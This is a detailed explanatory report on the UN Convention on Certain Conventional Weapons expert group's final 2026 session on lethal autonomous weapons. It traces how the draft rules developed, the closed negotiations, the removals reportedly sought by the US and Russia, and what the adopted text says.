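# US and Russian Cuts to the UN Draft Rules on Autonomous Weapons, September 2026

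## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks before the final session

A lethal autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. An expert group open to all the treaty's member states has led the talks since 2017. The group held its last session on a draft set of rules from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It agreed on a text in the early hours of 5 September, after the United States and Russia insisted on changes that removed several safeguards. The rules are not binding, but governments fought over them because many wanted to use the text as the starting point for a treaty and a few wanted no treaty at all.

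### What counts as an autonomous weapon

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then uses sensors to detect signals such as heat, movement, shape or speed. It compares these with a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a military vehicle, and attacks if they match, without anyone having chosen that particular vehicle. Navies already use anti-missile defences on warships that work this way. Air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software, so a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often with a person supervising, though the ICRC (2026) sees a trend towards loosening those limits.

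A remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, is not an autonomous weapon. It may fly on autopilot, but human operators select its targets and fire its weapons, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* explains.

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets or otherwise helps people decide whether to attack. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, points to the American military's use of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the war on Iran. Such software is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision. In practice the distinction can be slight, because an officer who approves every suggested target within seconds still formally makes the decision. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, especially under time pressure.

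### A treaty with five protocols and no votes

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty contains only general provisions; the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, and governments can add new ones. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five so far, covering weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left by wars. With the laser protocol of 1995, states banned a weapon before anyone had used it. The convention has 128 parties. They include all the major military powers, a point the expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stressed to UN members in May 2025 in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

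The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the one in December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to examine emerging technology in the field of lethal autonomous weapons. States outside the convention, the ICRC and campaign groups can attend as observers. Under the November 2023 mandate that still applied in 2026, the group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" and report to the Review Conference in November 2026. The instrument could be a legally binding protocol or a non-binding political declaration, and that choice was left to others.

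The text was never a treaty, and no one had agreed to use it as the basis for negotiating one. Some of the confusion comes from its wording, which included "it is prohibited" and "States must". Turkey complained on the first day of the last session that "should" kept turning into "must". In den Bosch answered, "We are not making a legally binding instrument," according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). For the text to become law, the parties would have had to open negotiations, conclude them, and then ratify the result state by state.

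The expert group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text, even for reasons unrelated to weapons. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the convention's annual meeting unless the meeting restricted observers, and the states had to meet informally. Under the draft's own terms, nothing in it had consensus until everything did, so a paragraph that delegations had provisionally settled months earlier could be disputed again on the last night.

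Governments can get around the rule. Any party can propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing from Stop Killer Robots, explains that the UN secretary-general then asks all parties for their views, and that a negotiating conference follows if a majority of them, meaning 65 or more, agree. Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The states with the most weapons may not join such a treaty, and the United States has joined neither of those two.

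### The law behind the text

The draft leaned throughout on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and above all on three of its principles.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This is hard for a machine because the difference often depends on context. The ICRC doubts that sensors can reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

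Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker has to weigh this for each situation, which can change while a weapon is in the air.

Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with the other two principles. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful. The duty to verify targets later became one of the disputed points in the text.

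The 1977 Additional Protocol I codifies many of these rules in detail. Russia is a party to it, but the United States, Israel, Turkey and India are not. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal duty, still binds states outside the treaty, but how closely it matches the treaty's wording is open to argument. On 31 August 2026, Turkey said it would not accept language from a treaty it had not joined, and doubted that most of the obligations under discussion had become custom. A Turkish lawyer may therefore see a new commitment in wording that a French or Brazilian lawyer would read as restating existing law.

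### From the first talks to the rolling text

In 2018 and 2019 the expert group adopted eleven principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. All the states in the group could accept these principles, probably in part because they did not specify exactly what a person has to do.

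The attempt to go further and set binding limits failed at the Review Conference of December 2021. Many states wanted such limits, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those against. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that the meeting could agree only to keep talking, with no clear objective. The American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, while Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign against the weapons, called it "a complete failure".

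In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a first joint appeal for new rules. According to UN News (2023), they called the targeting of people by machines a moral line that no one should cross. A month later the parties agreed on the new mandate, which ran for three years, longer than any before it. They asked the expert group to finish early if it could, preferably by the end of 2025.

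In den Bosch started a working draft in 2024 that became known as the rolling text. He revised it after each round of talks and described it as his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. It had five parts: a characterisation of the weapons, the application of existing law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. It was based on the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest.

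The expert group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025) shows how the tiers worked. The first tier prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The draft also prohibited the use of any weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. For everything else, it provided for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to secure this by such means as limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements, and ensuring that someone could switch the weapon off in time. The draft also called for legal reviews, testing and training.

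The first tier mostly named weapons and uses that existing law already rules out. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted more, in particular a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the rolling text did not include. The second tier contained most of what was new, and disagreement over it ran deeper. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the split in the 2025 sessions. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement and control, if only implicitly. The United States held that human judgement and control are useful ways of complying with the law but not requirements of it. Whether writing control into the text would restate an existing duty or create a new one depends on which view is right.

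### Growing support and a harder American line

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement in which 42 parties to the CCW called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin. *Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, put that position on the official record in November. The 42 included France, Germany and twelve other NATO members. The United Kingdom did not join, although it regularly calls the CCW its preferred forum, as the British campaign group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The statement did not specify that the resulting instrument had to be legally binding, which makes it more cautious than campaigners sometimes suggest.

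On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and China and Turkey were among those abstaining. A year earlier the United States had voted for a resolution on the same subject and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues list the change of administration in Washington and rising geopolitical tension among the likely causes of the shift. The resolution could not overrule any of its opponents in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

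At the expert group's session in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, largely because a group of African states joined. The United States refused to accept the term "human control" that week and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak. Varella connects the refusal with the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which had declined to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The timing fits, but the connection is her interpretation, and the United States had objected to control as a legal requirement before the dispute began.

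In den Bosch issued another revision on 5 June, this time using the phrase "control and human judgment", and put it into a draft final report on 7 July. On 11 August he circulated further suggestions for the disputed paragraphs, which delegations discussed in three rounds of informal consultations. On 25 August, the day of the last round, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and that negotiations on a binding instrument had to begin now. They did not demand a blanket ban (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026).

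It is hard to establish whether anyone had already crossed that line. A 2021 UN report said a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had probably hunted fleeing fighters in Libya on its own. Stop Killer Robots says armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But Reuters' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), published on the day of the appeal, said fully autonomous weapons were not known to have attacked people.

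### The line-up at the end of August

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign with a stake in the result, counted 130 countries that supported a legally binding instrument, including some outside the convention. The General Assembly vote also suggests broad support. Fewer states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text: over 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Those 66 were a majority of the 128 parties and one more than Article 8 requires. However, some of them may not have been willing to use Article 8 against the wishes of Washington and Moscow. Their stated aim was to negotiate inside the CCW, which attracted them because the big military powers belonged to it.

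Support for a treaty did not always mean restraint. Kahn noted in 2021 that China had backed a binding agreement but defined the weapons so narrowly that the agreement would not cover much of China's own equipment. Pakistan, one of the treaty's leading advocates, maintained that it needed such weapons against India unless a ban covered all countries.

Other governments considered existing law sufficient. The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, and its position had hardened over the previous six months, according to a senior diplomat cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey shared the preference. Israel also opposed a binding instrument, and the campaign's director put the number of opponents at about a dozen, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards,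 2026). In den Bosch had already conceded in a March interview that states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). He also saw a risk that some countries would write an agreement elsewhere if the talks produced none.

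## The final week and the closed talks of the last day

In den Bosch prepared the last session over the summer, largely in consultations without a public record. His text of 5 June replaced the "boxes" that had divided earlier versions with continuous paragraphs. He discussed it with the treaty's parties on 19 and 22 June and separately with observers on 24 June, before it went into the draft final report of 7 July. His suggestions of 11 August did not formally revise that draft.

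He gave delegations this chronology when he opened the session on 31 August, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations (2026). He said they had the room for only 30 more hours and that he would hold no round of general statements because everyone's positions were well known. The week's transcripts are unofficial and garble some words, but they and the webcasts are the main public evidence of which delegation asked for what.

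Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations did not "politicise" the work or accuse any state. It had set the same condition at the previous session. If the organisations broke it, Russia would treat the confirmation as void. In den Bosch took note and moved on. The condition discouraged campaigners in the public meetings from naming the governments they were criticising. The dispute over observers' rights returned in November and disrupted the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

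At first, delegations publicly debated the draft's paragraphs on the human role in using these weapons. Panama called them the heart of the discussion one afternoon early in the week, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. By Wednesday evening, the debate had moved to an informal session that was closed to civil society observers and had no webcast or official record.

### Thursday's draft

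On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft and gave delegations until 12:30 to read it. He had already made cuts himself, the largest being a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that morning, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties, so he left the subject to future negotiations. The word "explainable" had also been cut from a passage on how far people must be able to understand the weapons.

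Thirty-eight states then gave their first impressions. About a dozen, including France, Canada, Germany and South Korea, could accept the draft as it stood. Seven called it a minimum or a "landing zone" for agreement, and more than half of the 38 asked the others to preserve it or to seek only the changes that consensus strictly required. Norway said the draft might be the only landing zone the group could hope for, and a "razor-thin" one, and that it would find a weaker text hard to accept.

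These states were defending a compromise for which they had already made concessions, and few were enthusiastic about it. Switzerland, Austria and Norway said the draft fell short of their ambitions, and about ten delegations regretted the loss of the manufacturing paragraph.

The United States and Russia sounded cooperative at this stage. Russia called the draft another step in the right direction. The American delegate assessed it using three tests that Switzerland had proposed: whether the text was legally sound, whether it combined prohibitions with regulation, and whether it gave a solid enough basis for further work. He thought the draft did well on the last two. He described the remaining work, stating the law accurately, as "really a technical exercise".

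In den Bosch went through the draft paragraph by paragraph that afternoon. He skipped paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons, and paragraphs 34 to 37, which deal mainly with the human role and which he had reserved for the evening. He declared general agreement on a paragraph if nobody objected, and "parked" it if somebody did and no quick solution emerged. The United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon covers 18 paragraphs, of which five passed without objection. The other 13 stayed open, and the United States, Russia or both had asked for a change to each of them.

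| Paragraph | Subject | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Reach of the law of armed conflict | Narrow a phrase about technology | Restore the phrase in full |
| 31 | Prohibited weapons | Grammar only | Replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used" |
| 32–33 | Further prohibitions | Significant edits to both | Same change of verb; add a passage from 2019 to 32 |
| 38 | Legal reviews | Delete "must" and sub-paragraph (b) | Delete one sub-paragraph |
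| 39 | Testing and understanding the weapon | Tie to legal compliance; delete (c) or rework it | Shorten the clause on testing |
| 40–41 | Bias | Tie to legal compliance | No comment |
| 42 | Responsibility | Asked for time | Use both "responsible" and "accountable" |
| 44 | National measures | No comment | Replace "should" with "are encouraged to" |
| 45 | Suppressing violations | Limit to each state's own obligations | No comment |
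| 46 | Handling incidents | Replace "must" with "need to" | Replace "must" with "are encouraged to" |
| 47 | Design and development | No comment | Delete |

Other governments also had objections. Israel backed the American request to delete paragraph 39(c), Turkey wanted changes to the paragraphs on legal reviews and violations, and India supported several of the softer verbs Russia proposed. The United States and Russia did not act as a bloc in public. They argued with each other over paragraph 27, where the Russian delegate said he had never heard the American objection before.

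After Russia asked to reword the prohibition in paragraph 31, six states defended the existing wording: Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru. In den Bosch then stopped the discussion because he feared he would otherwise hear 41 statements. He advised delegates to reconsider any plans for Friday night and told delegations to be in Room 3 at seven for the informal session on paragraphs 34 to 37.

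### Friday and the night after it

UNODA (2026) lists no formal session for Friday morning. That day the Reuters correspondent Le Poidevin reported that three diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. Two diplomatic sources told her that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. One of them feared that delegations would run out of time and that provisions they had discussed for years could be left out. Delegations were still arguing over words such as "lethality" and over the section on human judgment and control, which Thursday's evening session had evidently not settled.

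Two diplomats also told Reuters that Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support on the draft text. The story did not name the countries. One of the diplomats saw the approaches as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. It could equally have been seeking allies for its own changes, or done both. The Russian mission declined to comment, and the American mission did not immediately respond.

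The last public meeting lasted about nine minutes. In den Bosch read out how the group understood paragraph 25, because he wanted the explanation on record before delegations adopted the paragraph that evening. Turkey then delivered a long list of reservations. Its delegate said the statement had been written for the moment of adoption, but that Turkey would not be able to give it then. In den Bosch suspended the meeting, "stopped the clock" and asked the parties to return to Room 3 at 19:30 to finish and adopt the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting officially on its last permitted day, however late it runs.

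The United Nations later shortened the recording of that meeting from 3 hours 14 minutes to nine minutes. The software's transcript, made from the longer version, contains only a few minutes of speech, so the three hours removed were probably waiting time.

Turkey's statement also indicates that at least two paragraphs were removed or merged with others between Thursday and the start of the final closed session. Its delegate cited the legal reviews as paragraph 37, but they had been paragraph 38 the day before. She placed the report's recommendations at paragraph 46, but on Thursday the substantive elements alone had run to paragraph 47.

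The states reached agreement after midnight. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, also places the consensus overnight. According to that report, the United States had sought flexibility in areas including those related to human judgment. UNODA's list of recordings ends with Friday afternoon, so the public has no webcast of the adoption.

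### The Washington Post's account

Three weeks later, on 26 September, the Washington Post published an account of the last day that shaped most later coverage. According to the summary of that account in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours that Friday revising the document. They removed a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. They made these changes after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had been asked to leave.

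Each of the two delegations included about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number sent by many other countries. The Indian news agency's version does not make clear whether that number covers only the other countries' lawyers or their whole teams. In 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the comparison is with the number of diplomats in other delegations, again nearly twice as many.

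The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) repeats this description of the sourcing. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

Much of the setting can be checked against public sources. In den Bosch said on Monday that he expected to hold evening consultations, and on Thursday Stop Killer Robots said it would not be present at that night's session. So the closure was a scheduled move to another room, which the phrase about cameras going off does not quite convey. The figure of 15 hours is plausible if the work began on Friday morning or around midday. It cannot describe only the session that began at 19:30, because that session would then have lasted until mid-morning on Saturday.

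The public record only partly shows who sought which cuts. On Thursday afternoon the American delegate said he would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c), which contained "reliable" and "predictable", though he was willing to work on its wording. Russia asked to delete the paragraph on design and development. But no delegation asked in Thursday's or Friday's public meetings to delete a provision on ethics or on reviewing AI-selected targets. For those two changes, the claim that the United States and Russia were responsible rests on the Post's sources and documents.

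Those sources may well be right, since their account fits the positions both governments took in public and Reuters had heard something similar before the talks ended. But the agreement between the two news organisations is weaker support than it seems, because both relied on unnamed people close to the talks and may have spoken to some of the same ones. People who leak details of a closed negotiation also tend to be unhappy with how it went.

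### What it means to remove a clause

In den Bosch controlled the draft, so no delegation in the expert group could delete a clause itself. A state that disliked a passage could ask him to change it and, if he did not, refuse to join the consensus. This gave any determined government something close to a veto over each sentence, which it seldom needed to threaten to use. On Thursday, in den Bosch was about to suggest the American wording, "need to," as a compromise for paragraph 46 when he saw that Russia would not accept it. "Then we have a problem here also," he said, and went on to the next paragraph.

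The states that had called Thursday's draft a minimum had the same veto, but none of them used it to refuse a weaker text. Cuba had said it could not accept language that diluted the prohibitions, and Mexico had rejected any dilution of the paragraph on design.

The most likely explanation is that they had more to lose from failure. They wanted a text to take to the Review Conference in November, and several had said on Thursday that missing elements could return in later negotiations. A government that considered existing law sufficient could more easily do without a text. But the difference was one of degree, since Russia said publicly that it had an interest in a result and the United States said it was eager to find a compromise. Both also had reason to prefer a weak text in Geneva to a stronger one that other countries might write elsewhere.

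If the Post's account is right, the two governments would agree only if certain passages were removed, and the other parties accepted that condition. "The United States and Russia removed the safeguards" is fair shorthand, but it omits the other parties' acceptance.

It also does not cover every loss. In den Bosch himself removed the manufacturing paragraph after objections from delegations he did not name. IANS mentions explainability among the safeguards missing from the final report, but it was already gone by Thursday morning, before the last night.

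### Closed drafting and its costs

Closed drafting was ordinary in these talks. In den Bosch said he had held evening consultations at earlier sessions, and he had met the parties privately in June and August. On Thursday several delegations wanted more closed drafting. India suggested an informal format for paragraphs that had received little attention. South Korea complained that nobody in the large room could see the proposed changes on a screen, and thought work would go faster in an informal session where everyone could. *Kyiv Post* noted that an earlier round of the group's talks, in 2018, had also ended in the early hours of a Saturday.

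Governments can also back down more easily in private. A diplomat who has defended a word in a public meeting may find it awkward to drop it in public an hour later.

谭 relays the Post's account that the changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. That is easy to believe. On Thursday, Sweden had not yet fully digested the details of a text available since the morning, and Turkey was waiting for a legal review in its capital. A team of five or six people cannot check the legal effect of each new phrase overnight as ten lawyers can, and officials at home may be asleep. The team has to trust the chair or a larger ally, or hold up the whole text over a sentence it has not had time to understand.

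Observers lost the chance to comment while comments could still change the draft. In den Bosch had consulted them separately, but on earlier drafts. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one of these consultations, held online on 28 January. On Thursday Stop Killer Robots warned that the words "as feasible", new in paragraph 36, could help make control measures optional, and Sri Lanka raised a similar objection minutes later. A delegate from Nottingham University pointed out that the draft had lost the word "human" before "control" in two places. All of these passages went to the informal session that evening, where the two organisations could not follow what happened to them.

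When the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday, the text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegations could next comment publicly the following week, when in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

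## What the agreed text says

UNODA lists the adopted report among the session's papers as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Three public statements give a fairly close picture of its contents. In den Bosch summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Turkey's delegate cited many of its paragraphs in her reservations on Friday, and Human Rights Watch listed what the final version lacks. Together, the statements establish the text's structure and most of what was cut, but less of its exact wording. Turkey spoke before the last closed session, so delegations may have changed some phrases afterwards.

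The first two of the report's four sections are procedural. The third, "Conclusions", contains the set of elements (the rules), and the fourth contains recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch was still considering in March whether to put the rules in an annex, as was done with the 2019 principles, and he planned no recommendations.

### Which weapons the text covers

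Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the rules cover. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization" rather than a definition, and one of its sub-paragraphs lets states revise it later. The December 2025 version referred to components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

On the first day of the last session, in den Bosch suggested replacing "can" with "to", so that the components would "operate together to identify, select and engage" a target. With "to", a government could argue that a weapon counts only if its makers intended it to find and attack targets by itself, whereas "can" covers any weapon able to do so. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more clearly to those functions, according to the United Nations transcript of Tuesday morning. The United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa wanted to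 restore "can".

The agreed wording is "is capable of", a more explicit form of "can". Before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of it. According to the United Nations transcript of Friday's meeting, he explained that these words govern everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement". A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. He added that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them.

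"Manner of engagement" probably refers to a phrase about force. In den Bosch had also suggested adding "with lethal force", which Israel, Japan and Greece supported. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise. The choice of phrase matters less under a capability test, which requires only that a weapon be capable of such force. A separate sub-paragraph also keeps a weapon within the characterisation when its use kills nobody, for example because it destroys equipment.

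The bigger change since December is that the characterisation now excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The December version contained only the opposite safeguard, that a weapon still counts if a person has merely set the parameters of its targets. The agreed text has both, so its scope depends heavily on the distinction between a specific group of targets and a set of parameters.

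In den Bosch said on Friday that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation" they have identified. If they choose only a category or class of targets, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. Norway had said on Tuesday that it thought the exclusion would cover an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, but not three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had picked out each of them. In den Bosch's formation resembles the convoy, but he did not mention scattered targets, so Norway's reading is the only one on that point.

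Delegations also argued about timing. One version of the exclusion required people to have determined the moment of engagement as well as the target. China objected that this would bring many weapons that are not autonomous under the rules, because operators of passively activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, cannot know that moment in advance. The United States proposed "timing of attack", the United Kingdom "circumstances of engagement", and Singapore a duty to take the anticipated circumstances into account. In den Bosch did not mention a timing condition in his explanation on Friday. If delegations dropped it, a weapon would fall outside the text even if a person had chosen its target long before the strike and much had changed since.

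No delegation challenged the chair's explanation when he read it out. But it is a chair's statement for the record, and governments that dislike it could later dispute its weight.

### Three cases

Suppose an operator sees a tank on a video feed, marks it, and releases a drone that follows and strikes it without further help. A person has determined the specific target, so the attack falls outside the characterisation. If the drone loses that tank and its software finds another, no person has determined the new target, so the exclusion no longer applies. The same model of drone can therefore fall inside or outside the characterisation depending on the attack. This is hard to reconcile with in den Bosch's statement that what matters is what a system can do.

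A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If its operators set it to hit any radar there, they have chosen a class of targets and a place, and the munition determines which radar to strike. It is then a lethal autonomous weapon system under the text. It would not be one if the operators had located a particular radar battery and sent the munition against that.

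The text also covers an automatic gun that defends a ship. Once the crew switches it on, the gun detects and fires at incoming missiles without anyone choosing a particular missile. It is covered even though it is defensive and shoots at objects. A gun with an automatic mode has the relevant capability even while the crew aims it by hand, although the exclusion for specific targets would then normally apply. Governments that want to exempt such guns could try to use the sub-paragraph on later revision, which in December referred to "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Coverage means only that the rest of the rules apply to the gun, not that it is unlawful.

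Some older weapons are harder to classify. The American think tank CNAS (2021) describes two-stage munitions, such as the Army Tactical Missile System. Human operators select a concentrated group of targets, and a carrier releases smaller munitions above it, each of which selects and attacks a target in the group on its own. By in den Bosch's explanation, this counts as a specific group, so the text does not cover the weapon even though no person chose the individual vehicles it hits.

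Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, argues that a definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. In Sari's view, even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate the identification or selection of targets, because people have always narrowed the range of possible targets beforehand. The exclusion partly follows this approach, but the words "is capable of" still focus on the machine.

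### From applicable law to responsibility

After the characterisation, the text affirms that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons. Accounts differ on how much other law it includes. Human Rights Watch says the final version refers only to IHL, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the text requires compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be somewhat wider than IHL. His account is consistent with Thursday morning's United Nations transcript, which shows that he took the wording of the general rule on use from the convention's preamble. Both readings are narrower than the December text, which referred to "international law, in particular IHL".

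Human Rights Watch confirms that the text still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It is less clear what happened to the prohibition on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC had singled out this prohibition in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a provision states must retain. On Wednesday, the American delegation called the prohibition unclear and duplicative but was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects.

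The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, explains how people exercise them, and lists measures. One of those measures was evidently still in the text on Friday evening, because Turkey recorded its own interpretation of it. In the December version of that measure, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Turkey understood the measure to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a person had already authorised.

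The ICRC had already noted in August that the July draft no longer contained one limit from this list, the December text's restriction of the weapons' use to "military objects". It wanted the limit restored in a stricter form that would allow attacks only on targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object, but a civilian bus that has carried troops can return to ordinary use before a weapon strikes it.

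The measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Under the December text, states were to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". In den Bosch softened this on Thursday, explaining that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. In August he had also dropped "realistic" from the passage on simulations in the testing provisions, because delegations could not agree on what a realistic simulation was. Australia wanted the word back because realistic tests give users grounds for confidence in the weapon, according to a United Nations transcript.

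The paragraph numbers that Turkey cited leave eight paragraphs between the legal reviews and the recommendations. Thursday's draft also had eight paragraphs between the legal reviews and the paragraph on design, covering testing, bias (two paragraphs), responsibility, individual accountability, national measures, violations and incidents. Unless delegations merged or added paragraphs, all eight were still there on Friday evening, and only the design paragraph was gone from this part of the text.

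The text very likely still contains the statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. None of the three accounts of the adopted text quotes it, but the summary by in den Bosch includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Peru praised the statement on Thursday afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, and no delegation publicly asked to delete it. The statement also repeats a principle that the group had adopted years before.

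### The two recommendations

The group recommended that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" the set of elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus on the "possible modalities" of the group's future work.

Neither recommendation mentions negotiations, so a government could endorse the elements and then argue for three more years of discussion, or treat them as the first draft of a protocol. Turkey called the qualifiers in the recommendations essential to its joining consensus, and repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Austria told the preparatory committee that the elements should now serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate.

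### Three versions compared

In the table, "weakened" means the wording is narrower or less demanding than it was in December, whether or not the change has any legal effect.

| Provision | Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | "can identify, select, and engage" | Kept; wording still open | Kept as "is capable of", with an exclusion for specific targets |
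| Law that applies to use | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Weakened | Weakened |
| Prohibition of inherently unlawful weapons | "It is prohibited" | Kept | Kept, probably with "must not" |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | "shall refrain" | Gone | Gone |
| Human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept as "control and human judgment" | Kept as "control and human judgment" |
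| Restriction to military objects | Present | Gone | Gone |
| Human review of AI-identified targets | No separate clause | Present, by the Washington Post's account | Gone, by the Post's account |
| Ethical considerations | Present | Kept | Gone |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | All but "explainable" | Gone |
| Understanding of the weapon | "are understood" | Weakened | Weakened |
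| Legal reviews | "should" | Kept, with "must" | Kept, with "must" |
| Design and development | Present | Kept | Gone |
| No transfer of responsibility to machines | Present | Kept | Very probably kept |
| Handling of incidents | "must" | Weakened | Probably kept; verb uncertain |

How much the cuts weakened the text depends on which earlier draft it is compared with. The four terms beginning with "predictable" were not in the December text. They were in the July draft report, and on Wednesday of the last week Stop Killer Robots welcomed the fact that in den Bosch had "reinstated" them, according to the United Nations transcript. Removing them in September therefore returned the text on this point roughly to where it was in December. The references to ethics and design were already in the December text, so removing them left the adopted text weaker than the December version.

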